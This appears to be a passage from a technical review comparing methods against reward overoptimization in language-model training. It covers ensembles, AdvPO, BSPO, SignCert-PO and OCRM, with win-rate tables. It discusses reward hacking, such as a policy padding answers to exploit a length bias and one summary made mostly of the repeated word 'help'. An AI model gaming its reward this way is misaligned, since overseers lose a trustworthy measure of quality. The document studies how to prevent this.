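A reward model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low, the text resembles its training data, and small changes have little effect on its output. Suppose labelers slightly preferred longer answers, and the reward model learned to add 0.1 points for every extra sentence. Thirty sentences of padding would then add 3 undeserved points to an answer's reward. The table shows why each method might let this happen.

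| Method | What triggers it | Why padding may escape |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Responses that the reference model rarely writes | The reference model sometimes writes long answers |
| AdvPO | Features that are rare in the training data | The data contain answers of many lengths |
| BSPO | Tokens that don't follow the text in the training data | Each added sentence is ordinary text |
| SignCert-PO | Advantages that a small change to the head would reverse | The head gives length a large weight |
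| Gradient regularization | A reward that rises more and more steeply | The reward rises at a constant rate |

SignCert-PO's formula makes its difficulty precise. Since $A_j$ is the product of $w$ and $z_j-\bar z$, the radius equals

$$\Delta_j=\lVert w\rVert\,|\cos\theta_j|$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the head's weights and the response's difference from the average. The radius is largest when a response differs from the others only in what the reward model rewards. If the reward model rewards length for its own sake, a response that differs only by its padding has the most secure sign of all.

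AdvPO and BSPO would probably intervene once the answers became longer than any in the training data, but by then the policy might have added a lot of padding. Conservative ensembles have the same weakness, since their members don't disagree about an error they share. Gradient regularization could even make matters worse. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it may favor a flat but incorrect optimum, where a small gradient would be falsely reassuring, though they didn't observe this in their experiments.

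Experiments with a gold model are poorly suited to finding such errors, because they treat any bias in the gold model's labels as true quality. If the gold model scores padded answers higher, a policy that learns to pad will appear to have improved.

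## Which approach does better when the two are tested side by side?

A fair test would train at least four policies, one for each combination of reward model (ordinary or more accurate) and training algorithm (standard or error-tolerant). Comparing two policies that differ only in the reward model or only in the algorithm would show the effect of that one change. The approaches should also use the same computing resources, because a developer with enough memory for three reward models could use one larger reward model instead.

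Three papers directly compare ensembles with error-tolerant algorithms, and each introduces one of those algorithms. None runs the full test, though the SignCert-PO paper comes closest.

### Five methods in six settings

Ono and colleagues ran the gold-model experiment on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. The labels had no added noise, and each proxy was the same size as its policy. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 nano for the larger ones. Plain training used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. The ensemble subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the mean score of three smaller proxies.

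The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's response to a reference response.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
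| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. The exception was summarization with Qwen 1.5B, where BSPO led by 11 points and SignCert-PO did no better than plain training. The ensemble did worse than plain training in all four summarization settings, and with Pythia 1B it did worse than the supervised model. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen 3B, most methods did not improve on the supervised model, and SignCert-PO's lead of 2.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation across its three runs.

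The ranking for Pythia 1B doesn't depend on the gold model. When Gemma 3, a Google language model unrelated to the others in the experiment, judged the same policies, the five training methods ranked in the same order, from 43.7% for SignCert-PO to 3.5% for the ensemble.

### Final policies and best policies

The 21.0% for plain training with Pythia 1B was measured after the policy had collapsed. That policy peaked at 55.8% during training, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. A developer who tested the policy regularly and stopped in time would therefore have been about 6 points behind SignCert-PO, not 39. SignCert-PO's main benefit here was that developers could train to the end without having to watch for a collapse. DPO finished at 49.2%, ahead of both AdvPO and BSPO.

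Plain training can also do much better on this task. In the experiments on OCRM, which retrains the reward model on reweighted old labels, ordinary PPO brought a Pythia 1B policy to 62.9% on Reddit summaries, also with a Skywork model as the gold model. Those runs used a different algorithm and a stronger KL penalty, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 21.0% still looks like a weak baseline.

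### How much the settings mattered

Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model. To choose settings this way in practice, a developer would have to train several policies and pay people to compare them.

SignCert-PO's results depend heavily on its main setting, the share of responses whose updates it reverses. With Pythia 1B, a share of 10% gave a win rate of 20.3%, no better than plain training, while 40% gave 60.0%. With Qwen 1.5B, 10% worked best, with a win rate of 66.0%, and 40% gave 60.1%. A developer who carried the best setting from one model to the other would have lost most or all of the benefit.

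The team also had to write its own versions of BSPO and AdvPO, because it found no public code for either. It ran every method three times in the first two settings of the table. In the other four, the figures for the ensemble and BSPO come from single runs, as do AdvPO's figures for the two larger summarization policies.

In another experiment, the team replaced SignCert-PO's weights with weights that depend only on the size of the advantage and ignore the reward model's features. This simpler version reached 54.3% with Pythia 1B, a gain of 33 points over plain training, compared with 39 for SignCert-PO. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the updates for responses that scored close to their group's average.

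### Why the ensemble did so badly

The ensemble's results conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who found that conservative ensembles matched or beat single reward models in PPO at every KL penalty they tried.

The size of the ensemble members doesn't explain the conflict. Ono and colleagues first tested whether several small reward models are better than one large one, using three proxies of 410 million parameters each so that together they roughly matched the single 1-billion-parameter proxy. Coste and colleagues instead compared one reward model with several of the same size. But when Ono and colleagues repeated their test with three 1-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 5.9%.

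Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 6.1% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Label noise can't be the reason either, because Coste and colleagues' ensembles also helped when the labels were clean.

Tuning could account for much of the difference. Ono and colleagues list six values tried for SignCert-PO's main setting, four for AdvPO's and three for BSPO's, but they list none for the weight of the ensemble's penalty. They also describe the penalty as proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, while Coste and colleagues used the variance. If the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 3 points, a penalty based on it grows by a factor of 6, but one based on the variance grows by a factor of 36. The variance penalty therefore restrains the policy much more on responses where the ensemble's members strongly disagree.

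The number of members may matter as well, since three did noticeably worse than four in Coste and colleagues' tests.

The conflict also appears only on summaries. On AlpacaFarm, which both teams used, Ono and colleagues' ensemble beat plain training by 11.4 points with the smaller policy and 4.6 with the larger one. But summarization can't fully explain the conflict, because Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles helped on Reddit summaries.

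One of the ensemble policy's summaries consisted mostly of the word "help" repeated. Either all three members overrated such text or the penalty was too small to matter. The paper doesn't report how much the members disagreed, so it is unclear which happened.

### More labels or a better algorithm

In the experiment closest to the four-policy test, Ono and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. They generated between one and 20 pairs of responses for each of 116,000 prompts, trained a proxy on each set, and trained policies with and without SignCert-PO. The table shows the win rates on summaries, with SignCert-PO at its best setting in each row.

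| Preference pairs | Pythia 1B: plain | Pythia 1B: SignCert-PO | Qwen 1.5B: plain | Qwen 1.5B: SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| 580,000 | 63.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 1.16 million | 55.3% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 2.3 million | 64.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

With Pythia 1B, increasing the number of labels fivefold, by 464,000, added 42 points to plain training. Changing the algorithm to SignCert-PO added 39 points without any new labels. Using both added 47 points, so the two gains mostly overlapped.

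With Qwen 1.5B, the extra labels added 28 points and SignCert-PO added nothing. With 580,000 pairs, SignCert-PO's best setting was 1.4 points ahead of plain training, but the average of its six settings was slightly behind. Each setting was run only once, so such a small lead for the best of six could easily be luck.

Ono and colleagues conclude that SignCert-PO does no harm when the reward model is already reliable. The results for Qwen support this if the setting is well chosen. With Pythia 1B and 2.3 million pairs, however, plain training beat SignCert-PO at all six settings, by 8 to 21 points. The team attributes poor results with more than a million pairs to overfitting of the proxy, but plain training had its highest win rate with the largest dataset. All these figures except those in the first row come from single runs, and the jumps between neighboring rows for Pythia 1B suggest a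 lot of random variation.

The experiment probably overstates what human labels would add, because the gold model labeled every pair without noise and more human labels would not remove a bias that the labelers share. The experiment also tested only the effect of more labels, not the effect of repairing wrong labels or using a better training objective.

More labels also made the proxies more accurate, but accuracy rose much less than the win rate. The team measured how often each proxy agreed with the gold model on the policy's own responses, averaged over training. For Qwen 1.5B under plain training, agreement rose from 65.8% to 66.9% when the number of pairs grew from 116,000 to 580,000, while the win rate rose by 28 points.

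The algorithm also affects measured accuracy. With Pythia 1B and 116,000 pairs, the same kind of proxy agreed with the gold model 52.9% of the time under plain training and 62.8% under SignCert-PO at its best setting. SignCert-PO leaves the reward model unchanged, so the difference comes from the responses the policy generated. With Qwen 1.5B, however, the most cautious setting raised accuracy to 71.7% but lowered the win rate from 66.9% to 53.6%.

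### Larger models and other KL penalties

SignCert-PO's advantage was smaller in the tests with larger policies. It was 8.4 points with Pythia 2.8B and 1.3 points with Qwen 3B. A Pythia 6.9B policy trained with a 1B proxy reached 89.0% with SignCert-PO and 87.3% without it, in one run each. One possible reason is that larger proxies stay accurate for longer. The Pythia 1B proxy lost accuracy much faster during training than the 2.8B proxy, although both started at about the same level.

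SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, but with Pythia 1B it did better than plain training at penalty coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01. Raising the coefficient above 0.01 kept the plainly trained policy closer to its starting point, but its gold score never reached SignCert-PO's peak.

### Combining the two approaches

An algorithm that doesn't change the reward model can also be used with an improved one. Ono and colleagues combined SignCert-PO with OCRM, retraining the reward model after every 100,000 responses.

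| Training, Pythia 1B on summaries | Original reward model | With OCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.0% | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.3% |

OCRM alone added 36.6 points, SignCert-PO alone added 39.0, and the two together added 41.3. Once either method had prevented the collapse, the other had little left to correct. The OCRM results come from single runs, and the 2.3 points that OCRM added to SignCert-PO are about one standard deviation of the results for SignCert-PO alone.

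OCRM also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a more accurate reward model. In an earlier test, moving the reference point alone produced about two thirds of OCRM's gain.

### The comparison in the AdvPO paper

*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the conference version of the AdvPO paper by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, adds a comparison that controls for the size of the reward models. AdvPO used one 7-billion-parameter reward model. The methods it was compared with used ensembles and penalized each response separately, and one of these ensembles had three reward models of the same size. GPT-4 and human labelers again compared the responses, and comparisons that neither method won are ties.

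| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: AdvPO wins / loses | Summaries: AdvPO wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA adapters | 65.5% / 19% | 84% / 16% |
| Three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| The same, with reference responses | 38% / 21.5% | 76% / 19% |
| Three 7-billion-parameter models | 29.3% / 21.9% | 60% / 33% |

AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries its lead over the ensemble fell from 57 points to 27 when the ensemble used models with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Much of its lead over the ensemble of smaller models therefore came from using a larger reward model.

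The reference responses may explain the rest. The 7-billion-parameter ensemble didn't have them. On summaries, the full AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 57 points and beat the ensemble by 27. On dialogue, the two margins were nearly the same. This indirect comparison suggests that a full-size ensemble is at least as good as AdvPO when neither has reference responses, though the ensemble needs about three times the resources for reward models.

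The uncertainty estimates show the same pattern. Disagreement among the three larger models tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards about as well as AdvPO's estimate did. Disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models tracked it much less well, and on summaries the correlation was negative.

### The comparison in the BSPO paper

Dai and colleagues trained four proxies for every ensemble, each as large as the single proxy used by their own method, BSPO. BSPO still reached the highest gold score at all three proxy sizes. It also did best in a test with 15% label noise, which lowered every method's gold score.

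Responses were close to the maximum length with the variance-penalized ensemble, as they were with the PPO policy, and shorter with the worst-case ensemble.

A further experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset rather than on a gold model's labels. GPT-4o compared the policies, and the table gives each policy's win rate against the starting policy.

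| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

After 158 steps, the ensemble beat PPO in 54% of direct comparisons, and BSPO beat the ensemble in 57%. The ensemble helped moderately here, as in Coste and colleagues' work, rather than collapsing as it did in the SignCert-PO paper.

In all three papers, the new method had the best overall results. The rankings were less consistent when another team ran the same methods. In Ono and colleagues' tests, BSPO did worse than plain training with both of the larger summarization policies, and AdvPO did worse with Qwen 1.5B. Ono and colleagues may have tuned these methods less well than the original teams did, or the methods may suit some models better than others.

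### What each approach needs

SignCert-PO took no longer per training step than plain training, while BSPO took 25–32% longer and AdvPO 45–53% longer. Ono and colleagues' ensemble also took no extra time, but only because its members were small. The table compares what the methods require beyond ordinary training with one reward model. Every method also has settings to tune, which requires some way to judge the resulting policies.

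| Approach | Labels | Memory | Time | Access to the reward model's training data | Errors it can address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or cleaner labels | Many new or rechecked labels | None | Retraining the reward model | Needed | Errors caused by scarce or wrong labels |
| Ensemble of separate models | None | One full reward model per extra member | Training and scoring with every member | Needed to train the members | Errors that the members don't share |
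| OCRM | None | Little | About 19% more for two retrainings | Needed, with the old policy's probabilities | Errors from fitting the old policy's responses instead of the current ones |
| AdvPO | None, but good reference responses help | One matrix | 45–53% more per step | Needed to compute the matrix | Wrong weights on unfamiliar features |
| BSPO | None | Little, if one network predicts both rewards and tokens | 25–32% more per step | Needed to learn which tokens it supports | Errors on text unlike the training data |
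| SignCert-PO | None | Almost none | Almost none | Not needed | Wrong advantage signs that a small change to the head would reverse |
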